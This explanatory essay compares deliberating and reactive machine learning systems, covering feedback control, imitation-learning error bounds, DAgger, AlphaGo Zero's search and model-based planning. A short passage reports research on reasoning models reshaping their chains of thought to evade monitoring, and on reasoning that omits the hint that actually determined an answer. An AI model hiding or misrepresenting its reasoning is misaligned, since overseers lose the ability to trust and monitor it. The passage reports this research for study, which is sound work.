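# Deliberation and fast reaction in machine learning systems: why step-by-step reasoning is hard to train, steer and evaluate

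## What deliberation, reaction and feedback mean

A machine learning system reacts when it turns an observation directly into a single candidate action. It deliberates when it generates, weighs or revises candidates before acting, for example by searching a tree of moves, comparing plans or writing out an argument. Deliberation may be harder to train, steer and evaluate because the system can take many internal steps before it gets any outside feedback.

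A thermostat and a language model working on a proof are near opposite extremes in how often they get feedback. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and reads the temperature again. If the switching was wrong, the next reading shows it. A lane-keeping system in a car works in much the same way. It takes a camera image, turns the wheel a little, and checks the car's new position. The language model may write ten thousand words of reasoning before anyone checks a line. If it makes an error in the third paragraph, nothing outside the text reveals it, and all the later reasoning may depend on it.

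A model's deliberation can run to ten thousand words. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3* reports that this 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question on a mathematics competition, up from 12,000 for the previous version. Newer models can also use fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Reaching about 27% accuracy took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December.

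A policy is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Dolan and Dayan's *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the standard setting in which a system learns one. The setting consists of states, the actions available in each state, the transitions those actions cause, and utilities that measure how good each state is. The learner looks for the action in each state that leads to the most utility over the long run. Reinforcement learning methods do this by trial. The system acts, receives a reward, and changes its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. For a lane-keeping policy, the state is roughly the camera image and the action is a steering angle. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

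A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

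### Propose, promote, act

A vocabulary from writing on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, splits a decision into three operations. Propose takes the current state and generates one or more candidates. Promote gives each candidate a weight, often a plain numerical score. Act turns the weighted candidates into activity in the world, in the simplest case by picking the top one and carrying it out. Writing S for the state, X for a candidate, V for a weight and A for an action:

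- Propose: S → {X}, with at least one candidate
- Promote: S, {X} → {V}
- Act: {(X, V)} → A

A reaction is the case with exactly one X. Promote then has nothing to do, and the proposal runs straight through to the act.

At five in the afternoon, an electrically heated room is at 62°F, its owner wants 65°F, and electricity gets cheaper at six. A plain thermostat has one candidate action, turning the heat on, because the reading is below the target. A deliberating controller might propose three: full power now, half power now, or no heat until six. It runs each through a model of the house. The model might predict a cost of $1.20 and no discomfort for full power, $0.95 and half a cold hour for half power, and $0.70 and one cold hour for waiting. If the owner has set the price of a cold hour at 40 cents, the totals are $1.20, $1.15 and $1.10, so the controller waits.

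Now suppose someone has left a window open. The room cools much faster than the model of the house predicted, so waiting was a mistake. The thermostat makes no predictions and responds to whatever the next reading shows. The deliberating controller recovers nearly as well if it takes a new reading every ten minutes and plans again, but not at all if it fixed the whole evening's schedule at five.

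Deliberation is not stronger than reaction in general, because carefully weighing the candidates doesn't help if the right one never came up. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is a reaction because it computes a single proposed change at each step and applies it. Random mutation followed by selection tries many candidates, but it typically needs far more computation to get as far because its proposals are much worse.

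The definitions are tentative, and their use of the word "control" can mislead. Control here means repeated deliberation or reaction, where each act leaves the system able to decide again. A thermostat, for example, is a controller built from repeated reactions. The claim that deliberation is harder to control than reaction, in the ordinary sense of the word, does not follow from these definitions and needs its own evidence.

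Language models fit the scheme a little awkwardly. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes reasoning models as generating and comparing several outcomes before they select an answer, which is almost exactly Propose and Promote. But a chain of thought need not contain alternatives, and may follow a single line from question to answer. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* draws a related distinction. A direct optimiser assesses particular courses of action and picks the best, while an amortised one applies a learned mapping from inputs to solutions. A reasoning model is plausibly some of each, with an amortised network producing, token by token, a text that may or may not amount to a search.

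### Open loop and closed loop

The open window mattered because of what the controller could observe after it had decided. Engineers call a system closed loop if it measures the output it is trying to control and uses the measurement to choose its next action, and open loop if it does not. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a standard engineering textbook, shows the difference with a car's cruise control. Let r be the speed the driver wants, y the actual speed, u the throttle angle in degrees and w the slope of the road in per cent. Each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each per cent of slope costs 5 mph, so

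y = 10u − 5w.

An open-loop controller sets u = r/10 and leaves it there. Then y = r − 5w: on the flat the car does exactly 65 mph, and on a 1% slope it does 60. A closed-loop controller reads the speedometer and sets u = 10(r − y). Substituting and solving gives

y = (100r − 5w)/101,

and the same slope now costs about 0.05 mph, a hundred and one times less. (The car also settles at about 64.4 mph on the flat, which an engineer can fix by nudging the target upward.) The controller has no information about the hill. It corrects for it all the same, and it would correct for a headwind or a tired engine too.

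The calculation covers only steady speeds. According to the Pearson textbook, once delays and momentum are included, strong feedback can make the response worse or even unstable, as when a public-address system squeals because the microphone picks up its own loudspeakers. Feedback also corrects errors only after they occur. The textbook compares driving on simple feedback to driving in thick fog, where only the road immediately ahead is visible. Looking further ahead is clearly useful, and it is a large part of what deliberation is for.

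Whether a system deliberates is separate from whether it gets feedback. The fixed throttle is a reaction in an open loop, and the thermostat is a reaction in a closed one. A robot that plans twenty movements, makes the first, then looks and plans again is deliberating in a closed loop. A language model that reasons at length without tools is deliberating in an open loop, or nearly so. It reads its own earlier words at every step and may notice a contradiction among them, but those words contain no new information from outside. If it runs a piece of code and reads the result, the loop closes briefly.

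### Habits and goals

Psychologists made a similar distinction long before language models existed, between habitual actions, which are triggered by the situation, and goal-directed actions, which depend on what the animal expects to get and whether it still wants it. Drummond and Niv's *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* describes the standard test. Rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by injecting the rats after a meal with a substance that makes them ill, and later offer the lever again without delivering any food. Moderately trained rats press much less, while extensively trained rats keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

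Reinforcement learning supplies a formal account of the difference. A model-free learner, which corresponds to habit, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every action it compares what it got with what it expected,

δ = r + V(s′) − Q(s, a),

where r is now the immediate reward and V(s′) the value of the state it has arrived in. It then moves the stored value by a fraction of δ. A model-based learner, which corresponds to goal-directed choice, keeps a map of which actions lead where and simulates possible routes before choosing. If it hears that a road has closed, it can plan another way at once. The model-free learner has to drive into the roadblock, probably several times, because its stored number is a single total with no record of which part came from that road.

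Two findings support opposite answers to whether deliberation is harder to control. The first is that a planner's errors build up the further ahead it simulates, because its model of the world is never quite accurate. Drummond and Niv use this to explain an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. Rats that had eaten their fill kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less, as if they planned the action closest to the food and did the earlier one out of habit. On this account, the brain uses planning or habit depending on which gives the more certain estimate, and planning becomes less certain the further ahead it extends. Other explanations are possible, and the experiment was on rats, but errors can build up this way in any planner with an imperfect model.

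Working out which of several steps deserves credit for a result is one of the harder problems in training long reasoning. In the "two-step task", a model-based learner, which deliberates by planning ahead, solves this problem better than a model-free learner, provided its model of the task is correct. A person's first choice in this task leads to one of two places 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The person then makes a second choice, which earns a reward with a probability that drifts slowly over time. If a rare transition ends in a reward, a model-free learner repeats the first choice, even though it led there by luck. A model-based learner switches to the other first option because that is more likely to lead back to the same place.

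Habit and reaction are not exactly the same. A model-free learner choosing between two levers looks up a stored value for each and takes the higher, so strictly it weighs two candidates, though it simulates nothing. Psychologists also disagree about whether habits are model-free. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* examines a competing account in which a planner selects a whole sequence of actions at once. On that account, a habit would be more like a plan running in an open loop than a reaction. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, as its title suggests, supports a gradation from habitual to controlled processing rather than two separate systems. Machine learning systems can also combine deliberation and reaction. For example, a game program can search a few moves ahead and then use a learned judgement of the position.

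### Three meanings of control

"Harder to control" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to another. To an engineer, controlling a system means keeping it on course, such as keeping a room near 65°F, a car in its lane, or a proof valid. The repeated deliberation described above falls under this meaning.

A developer or user may instead use "control" to mean that people can shape how the system works, for example by asking for a short answer or a particular method and getting it. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) uses the word in this sense and reports that training for long reasoning often makes models worse at following instructions, especially as their output lengthens. A model could be very bad at following instructions and still do its mathematics correctly.

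The remaining meaning concerns a model's control over its own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* defines "CoT controllability" as a model's ability to control properties of its chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor. OpenAI measures this indirectly, by giving models instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding a certain word, and counting how often they comply. No frontier model it tested complied more than 15.4% of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the research paper on the same tests, reports that models do better at ordinary instruction following, which concerns visible behaviour. Low compliance is a drawback for users who want to direct the reasoning, but it helps overseers who want to read it, since a model that cannot reshape its reasoning probably cannot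 hide much in it.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim that deliberation with little outside feedback is harder to control than a learned reaction combines three statements, each of which could be true without the others.

One part of the claim is that errors made midway go uncorrected. Suppose that each step of an argument is sound with probability 0.99, that errors are independent, and that one bad step ruins the result. A hundred steps are then all correct with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the system catches and repairs nine in ten errors as it goes, only one step in a thousand is left with an error, and the probability rises to about 90%. The result depends heavily on the repair rate, so this part of the claim fails if systems can reach a high rate without outside help.

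Each step also gets little training signal. Marking a final answer right or wrong gives at most one bit of information, which training has to spread over perhaps 23,000 tokens, both sound and unsound. A driving policy, by contrast, can get a correction for every image. Developers can reward individual reasoning steps, which gives more signal if the steps are judged well. With a very large number of attempts, though, even a small signal may be enough.

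The last is that evaluators see too little. They cannot tell from a correct final answer alone whether sound reasoning produced it, or whether the same reasoning would work on the next problem.

The main rival view is that deliberation adds no difficulty of its own, and that the quality of feedback and checking matters instead. Reactive systems certainly go wrong when the feedback is bad. The Pearson textbook describes a thermostat in a living room with a roaring fire, which keeps that room at the right temperature while someone freezes in the study. It also describes a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300°, and whose supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap. Reasoning models give the view some support as well, since Transformer reports that their major gains have come particularly in domains where answers are easy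 to verify. These gains count against a strong version of the thin-signal argument, because a check on the final answer can evidently train long reasoning effectively. They are weaker evidence about domains where no such check exists.

A check can also come from inside the system. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* argues that a system can go a long way before feedback arrives if it has a learned internal evaluator and its exploration improves that evaluator faster than the evaluator's errors compound. This condition can fail, and the disagreement is partly about how often it holds.

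Deliberation and scarce feedback tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one makes a system harder to control. Comparing a thermostat with a model writing a proof changes both at once. A fairer test would hold the feedback fixed and lengthen only the deliberation. If control then got worse, deliberation would be to blame. If control got worse only when feedback was reduced, the cause would be scarce feedback. Some systems allow at least part of this test, because users can switch the reasoning off. *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1 transformed the industry* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 160 million tokens on one set of benchmarks with reasoning on and 7.4 million with it off. It scored much lower with reasoning off, so the extra steps helped more than they hurt on those tasks.

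Some people argue that written reasoning is easier to oversee than a reaction because a person can read it. A driving network produces a steering angle and many internal numbers that mean little to anyone, while a reasoning model produces text that OpenAI says is currently generally interpretable and easy to monitor. The argument depends on whether the text shows what determined the answer. Anthropic, another AI developer, has found that sometimes it doesn't, because a hint in the question can lead a model to a particular answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

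## A driving policy trained on demonstrations

A policy that steers a car by reacting to camera images gets feedback very often, but it can still drift badly, mainly because of its training data. Scarce feedback is therefore not the only thing that makes a system hard to control.

The simplest way to train a driving policy is behaviour cloning. An expert drives, a computer records each image with the expert's steering angle, and a network learns to predict the angle from the image. Nobody has to define good driving, and the network gets a correct answer for every image.

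Supervised learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use will resemble its training data. Driving breaks that assumption because the network's steering determines which images it receives next. Suppose it turns slightly too little on a bend and the car ends up half a metre closer to the verge. A good driver is rarely there, so the data contain few images from that position and few examples of how to get back. The next steering angle is therefore likely to be worse, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar. Although the system runs in a closed loop, with the camera showing the drift in every frame, the network has never learned to correct it.

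### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the extra cost caused by these errors grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e_t be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t. The average of e_t over all steps is ε, the learner's error rate on the expert's own states.

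Until its first mistake the learner does what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most e_t. After that there is no guarantee about anything, so assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 on that step and on every step that remains. That makes T − t + 1 steps, and adding up over all the times at which the first mistake could happen gives

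extra cost ≤ Σ e_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ e_t = εT².

One factor of T comes from having more chances to make a first mistake, and the other from having longer to suffer for it.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. With T = 1,000 it is 1,000, which is the most the learner could lose, so the bound is uninformative. It is also somewhat loose. A policy with a constant 0.1% chance per step of making its first mistake, and no ability to recover, would on average spend about 4.9 of 100 steps off course, or about 368 of 1,000, so making the task ten times longer leads to about 75 times as many steps off course. A policy that recovered immediately after every mistake would lose about 0.1 steps in the shorter task and 1 step in the longer one.

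The bound assumes that costs are capped and that ε counts any departure from the expert's action, however slight, as a full mistake. It assumes nothing about whether the policy can recover from a mistake, so it covers the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some problems reach quadratic growth. Driving on a narrow road along a cliff might be one of them, while the same error rate would do much less harm on a wide, flat field.

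### Letting the learner make the mistakes

The same paper proposes a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing examples by letting the learner drive:

1. The expert drives, and the network trains on the recorded images and angles.
2. The network drives. For each image it encounters, the expert supplies the angle that he or she would have chosen.
3. These new examples join the old ones, and the network trains again on the whole collection.
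4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that does best on validation.

The expert can also drive for some of the steps during data collection, because an early version of the network may otherwise spend most of its time in places a better version would never reach.

The gain comes from measuring ε on the learner's own states instead of the expert's. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine that the learner drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, so it adds at most u times the probability that the learner gets that action wrong. Going from a run in which the expert drives throughout to one in which the learner does takes T such moves, and so

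extra cost ≤ uTε.

If an expert can always recover at a cost of 5, the bound for ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000 falls from 1,000 to 5.

The improvement disappears if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, because u is then about as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger also can't help much if the network is too simple to learn both normal driving and recovery, because ε then stays high on the learner's states however many labels the expert supplies. The formal guarantee requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT and a strongly convex loss, a condition that deep networks generally don't meet. In practice, somebody also has to label all those images, and the learner has to make real mistakes, which are more dangerous on a motorway than in a video game.

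Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the steering, and a simple linear controller learned to set the angle five times a second from the game image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. One lap gave about 1,000 examples. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering from errors. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that gradually replaces the expert with a mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

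In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could simulate exactly what each action would lead to. A reactive policy was therefore learning from a deliberating one. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, leaving no examples in the data of what to do right next to one. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner supplied labels for those positions, and the policies learned to jump free. They travelled much farther than the cloned policy, averaging 2,980 units per stage, or 3,030 when the planner shared control in the early rounds. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

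The labels in these experiments correct individual actions and contain no information about results. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that the earlier interactive methods neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action's consequences are, and propose a version that uses it. Plain DAgger can treat a harmless wobble in the middle of the road and a wrong turn at the edge as errors of the same size.

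### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step, which leaves out how the errors are distributed across runs. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of steps in runs of 1,000 steps. The disagreements might fill every step of 0.1% of the runs, or each run might contain exactly one. The per-step rate is the same, but 99.9% of runs are perfect in the first case and none are in the second.

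Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore analyse whole runs. If the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a fraction ρ of runs, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, then the expected loss is at most Rρ. They show that behaviour cloning controls this run-level error directly if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. With n recorded runs and a set of |Π| policies to choose from, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

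8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

T does not appear in the bound. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with T and the loss grows linearly. Earlier theory had guaranteed linear growth only for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on this for every set of policies, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

The result depends on three strong assumptions. The set of policies must contain the expert's policy exactly. The same parameters must be used at every step, since otherwise there is more to learn in a longer task. The expert must also be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state. If the expert acts partly at random, learning is slower, and the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of T when each step has its own reward.

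In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner and the expert the same network architecture so that the policy set would contain the expert. They varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps. As the task got longer, the learner's loss relative to the expert stayed largely the same for Walker2d, a simulated walking figure. It fell slightly in the Atari game Beamrider and rose slightly in a simple car game with obstacles.

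This is consistent with the karts that kept falling off. A linear controller looking at a tiny image almost certainly can't reproduce a human driver, so the assumption that the policy set contains the expert probably failed there. Some error would then remain however many laps the expert drove, and with no examples of recovery it would keep compounding. Foster and colleagues expect cloning to be unstable in practice and interaction to help, and say that existing theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain when. They also construct cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length. For example, an expert's first move may be very hard to imitate, but a poor imitation may be easy to correct on the next move.

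### Steering angles are continuous

Both analyses have trouble with steering angles, which can take any value in a range. Strictly, a network that predicts 4.01° when the expert chose 4.00° has made a mistake. It will make mistakes like this on practically every frame, so ε equals 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that collecting more data can't fix this, since a learner can come arbitrarily close to a continuous expert and still almost never match it exactly.

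If we instead measure how far off the steering angle is, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error in use over T steps is at least 1.05^T times the error on the expert's data, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially with or without the expert's control.

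A one-dimensional example, simpler than their proof, shows how this can happen. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose that without steering, each step multiplies x by either 1.05 or −1.05, and that the demonstrations don't reveal which because the expert never leaves the centre. If the learner corrects by adding kx for some number k, each step multiplies the distance by k + 1.05 in one case and k − 1.05 in the other. For any k, at least one of these has size 1.05 or more, so the error grows in at least one of the two cases. The proof itself uses a two-dimensional system that would settle down if left alone, but imitating the expert forces the learner to make a correction that destabilises one of the two possible systems.

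This lower bound applies to smooth policies that look only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. It also assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. If the system is unstable when left alone, the result is worse, because error can then grow like 2^T for any method that learns only from expert demonstrations. Plain cloning does well, however, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The theorems concern the hardest problems of a given type, so they don't conflict with the walking figure, which also has continuous actions but showed no such growth.

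An evaluator could easily miss the problem. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a policy on their difficult system, its error on held-out expert data fell throughout training, but its error when it controlled the system rose. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. A test on the expert's states would have ranked the policies in the wrong order.

### Looking less often

Robot policies often predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before the next observation, which is called action chunking. Control engineers usually advise against running open loop like this, but Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) show why it can work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the policy's error when deployed is at most a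 constant times its error on the expert's data, however long the task.

Suppose the policy's flawed response multiplies any existing error by 5 each time it observes the state, while the system's own dynamics shrink errors by 20% per step. Observing the state at every step multiplies the error by 5 × 0.8 = 4 each time. Observing it every eighth step multiplies the error by 5 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.84, every eight steps, so the error shrinks over time. Feedback was harmful here because the policy had learned the wrong response to it.

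In a simulated robot task of hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting longer sequences but executing only the first action had much less effect. The policy chose target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moved the arm to them. The policy could execute chunks open-loop because this controller used feedback to keep the system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

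For unstable systems, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The noise repeatedly pushes the system slightly off course and the expert corrects it, which supplies the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. A mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs performed about as well as DAgger on the simulated runner, without anyone labeling the learner's own mistakes. If the system responds smoothly and the expert can recover from small disturbances, the bound grows linearly with T rather than exponentially.

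### From roads to written reasoning

When a language model reasons at length, most of its state is text it wrote itself. If it was trained to imitate good text, it learned to continue correct passages but must then continue its own. In a 2006 example that Ross and colleagues cite, Kääriäinen described a predictor that learns to produce each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate ε, and then has to predict from its own outputs. For ε = 0.001, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items and about 284 in 1,000.

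Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on handwriting recognition. A program that recognised each letter separately got 82% of letters right. When the program also used its own guess at the previous letter, accuracy rose to 83.6% with training on correct previous letters and to 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, perhaps because only a small part of the program's input came from its own output. A model writing a long chain of thought gets much more of its input from its own output.

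The exponential results for steering angles don't transfer directly to language models, because tokens are discrete and a model can match one exactly. The analysis by Foster and colleagues fits language models better, since they are usually trained with the logarithmic loss and use the same parameters to produce every token. But human writers are not deterministic, and longer problems are often harder. When Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to complete sequences of brackets, its loss increased with length, which they attribute to the task becoming more complex. How often real reasoning models make errors at each step, and how often they catch them, has to be measured separately.

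Action chunking worked because the physical system shrank errors while the policy acted without new observations. The error in a false statement doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, so action chunking gives no reason to think that long stretches of reasoning without outside feedback are safe.

Recovering from a mistake may be easier in text than on a road, though. A competent mathematician who took over a half-finished proof containing a mistake could usually cross out the bad part and carry on, so u would often be small. Noticing the mistake is harder, because a model reasoning without tools has no equivalent of the camera's view of the verge.

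DAgger would also be laborious to apply to step-by-step reasoning, because someone would have to read the model's flawed partial arguments and write the right next step for each. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts trains it on the states it reaches, but it doesn't provide a correction for each one.

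## Game search with exact rules and with learned models

A Go program can consider thousands of future positions without outside feedback and find a much better move than its first guess. Deliberation works well here because the rules determine the exact result of every move the program considers. When a learned, slightly inaccurate model replaces the rules, lookahead usually becomes less reliable the further it goes.

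AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example of search with exact rules. According to DeepMind (2017), the program started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and beat an earlier version that had defeated a champion by 100 games to 0.

### How the search works

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move and a value v. The value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Playing the move with the highest p, without searching ahead, would be a reaction.

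To deliberate, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. For every move a from a position s in the tree, it stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of times N(s, a) that the search has followed the move, and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions it led to. Each simulation then goes through four stages:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), until it arrives at a position it has not yet evaluated.
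2. Expansion. It adds that position's legal moves to the tree.
3. Evaluation. The network supplies a value v for the position and a probability for each of the new moves.
4. Backup. The program goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and updates each average Q with v.

The term U encourages exploration:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The sum runs over all moves b from the position, and c is a constant. U is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. U shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on Q.

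Suppose a player has two legal moves, A and B, with P = 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and let c = 1. Untried moves start with Q = 0. The values in the last column are invented for the example and are given from that player's point of view.

| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Move followed | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, higher P) | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A | −0.8 |
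| 3 | 0.08 | 0.28 | B | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.27 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.33 | B | +0.2 |

The second simulation goes one move deeper and reaches a strong reply to A. This lowers A's average to −0.3, and the search switches to B. After five simulations the visit counts are 2 for A and 3 for B, so the search favors B, although the network alone gave A a probability of 80%. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds per move. Early in the game, it chose moves with probability proportional to their visit counts, for variety. After that, it played the most-visited move.

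The program corrected its initial assessment of A without any new outside information. The rules guaranteed that the opponent's reply was legal and that it led to the same position as it would on a real board. The values are less certain. Most simulations stop well before the end of the game, so the search usually relies on the network's estimate of who is winning. The rules supply the exact result only when a simulation reaches a finished game.

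### Training the network on its own searches

The search is usually a much stronger player than the network that guides it, so its choices can serve as training examples. AlphaGo Zero plays a whole game against itself, searching at every move, and records each position with the search's probabilities π and the eventual winner z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

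plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. In the example above, π is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the second term is about 1.05 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.67 if they matched the search exactly. The next search starts from the improved network, and its results become new training examples.

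Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, call this kind of loop expert iteration, a name from 2017 work by Anthony, Tian and Barber. AlphaGo Zero's loop resembles the Super Mario experiment, except that its search improves along with the network, while the Super Mario planner stayed fixed.

Expert iteration largely solves the problem that a game's result provides little training signal. The winner of a 200-move game is one bit of information, but the search adds a full set of move probabilities at each of the 200 positions. The program computes these extra targets by working out some of the consequences of the rules, then trains the network to predict them. The targets are only as good as the search, so a search based on wrong rules would train the network to choose wrong moves just as efficiently.

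A program that learns from games against itself might also reinforce its own errors. The rules and the real winner of each game limit this, and Silver and colleagues added further checks. A new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best before it could generate training data. The program also resigned when its estimated chance of winning was low, so they made it play 10% of games to the end. This let them keep the share of resigned games that it could have won below 5%.

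Search made the finished AlphaGo Zero much stronger. With five seconds of search per move, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000, though nobody could measure that directly.

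The fast network was still a strong player, because training had given it much of the benefit of deliberation without the need to deliberate during play. Its rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had defeated the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors.

A network trained on human expert games played worse than the self-taught network with the same architecture, even though it predicted professional moves more accurately (54.3% against 49.0%). The self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. As with the driving policies, accuracy in predicting an expert's decisions was a poor guide to performance.

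The method also worked outside Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a slightly simpler version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). In 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network concentrated the search on promising moves. Its strength also rose faster with thinking time than Stockfish's did, so longer deliberation doesn't have to be less reliable, at least when every simulated step is exact.

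### When a learned model replaces the rules

Nobody can write down exact rules for how a car slides on gravel or how a robot's foot meets the floor, but a program can learn a model from recorded experience. The model predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. To plan, the program runs the model forward, usually feeding its predictions back in as inputs, so errors can compound as they do for a cloned driving policy.

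The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong the total can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in a predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next state, adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. A discount factor γ makes each step's reward count for slightly less than the one before, so that the effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the same policy runs in the real world and in the model, its true and predicted values differ by at most

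ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Reward errors grow in proportion to the horizon, and transition errors with its square, for the same reason as in the quadratic bound for driving. An error of ε_T puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. For a task of exactly H steps without discounting, the bound is

ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1)/4.

Lobel and Parr also derive a smaller bound, which uses the fact that a model can't misplace more than 100% of the probability. With exact rewards, this bound is H − (2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H). If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, then ε_T = 0.02 and the bound is H − 100(1 − 0.99^H).

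| Steps planned ahead | Largest possible total reward | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

The same model is quite accurate over ten steps but nearly useless over a thousand. The smaller bound cannot be improved, because an example reaches it exactly. In that example, a machine earns one point at every step forever, but the model wrongly gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. Over 100 steps, the model predicts about 63.4 points instead of 100.

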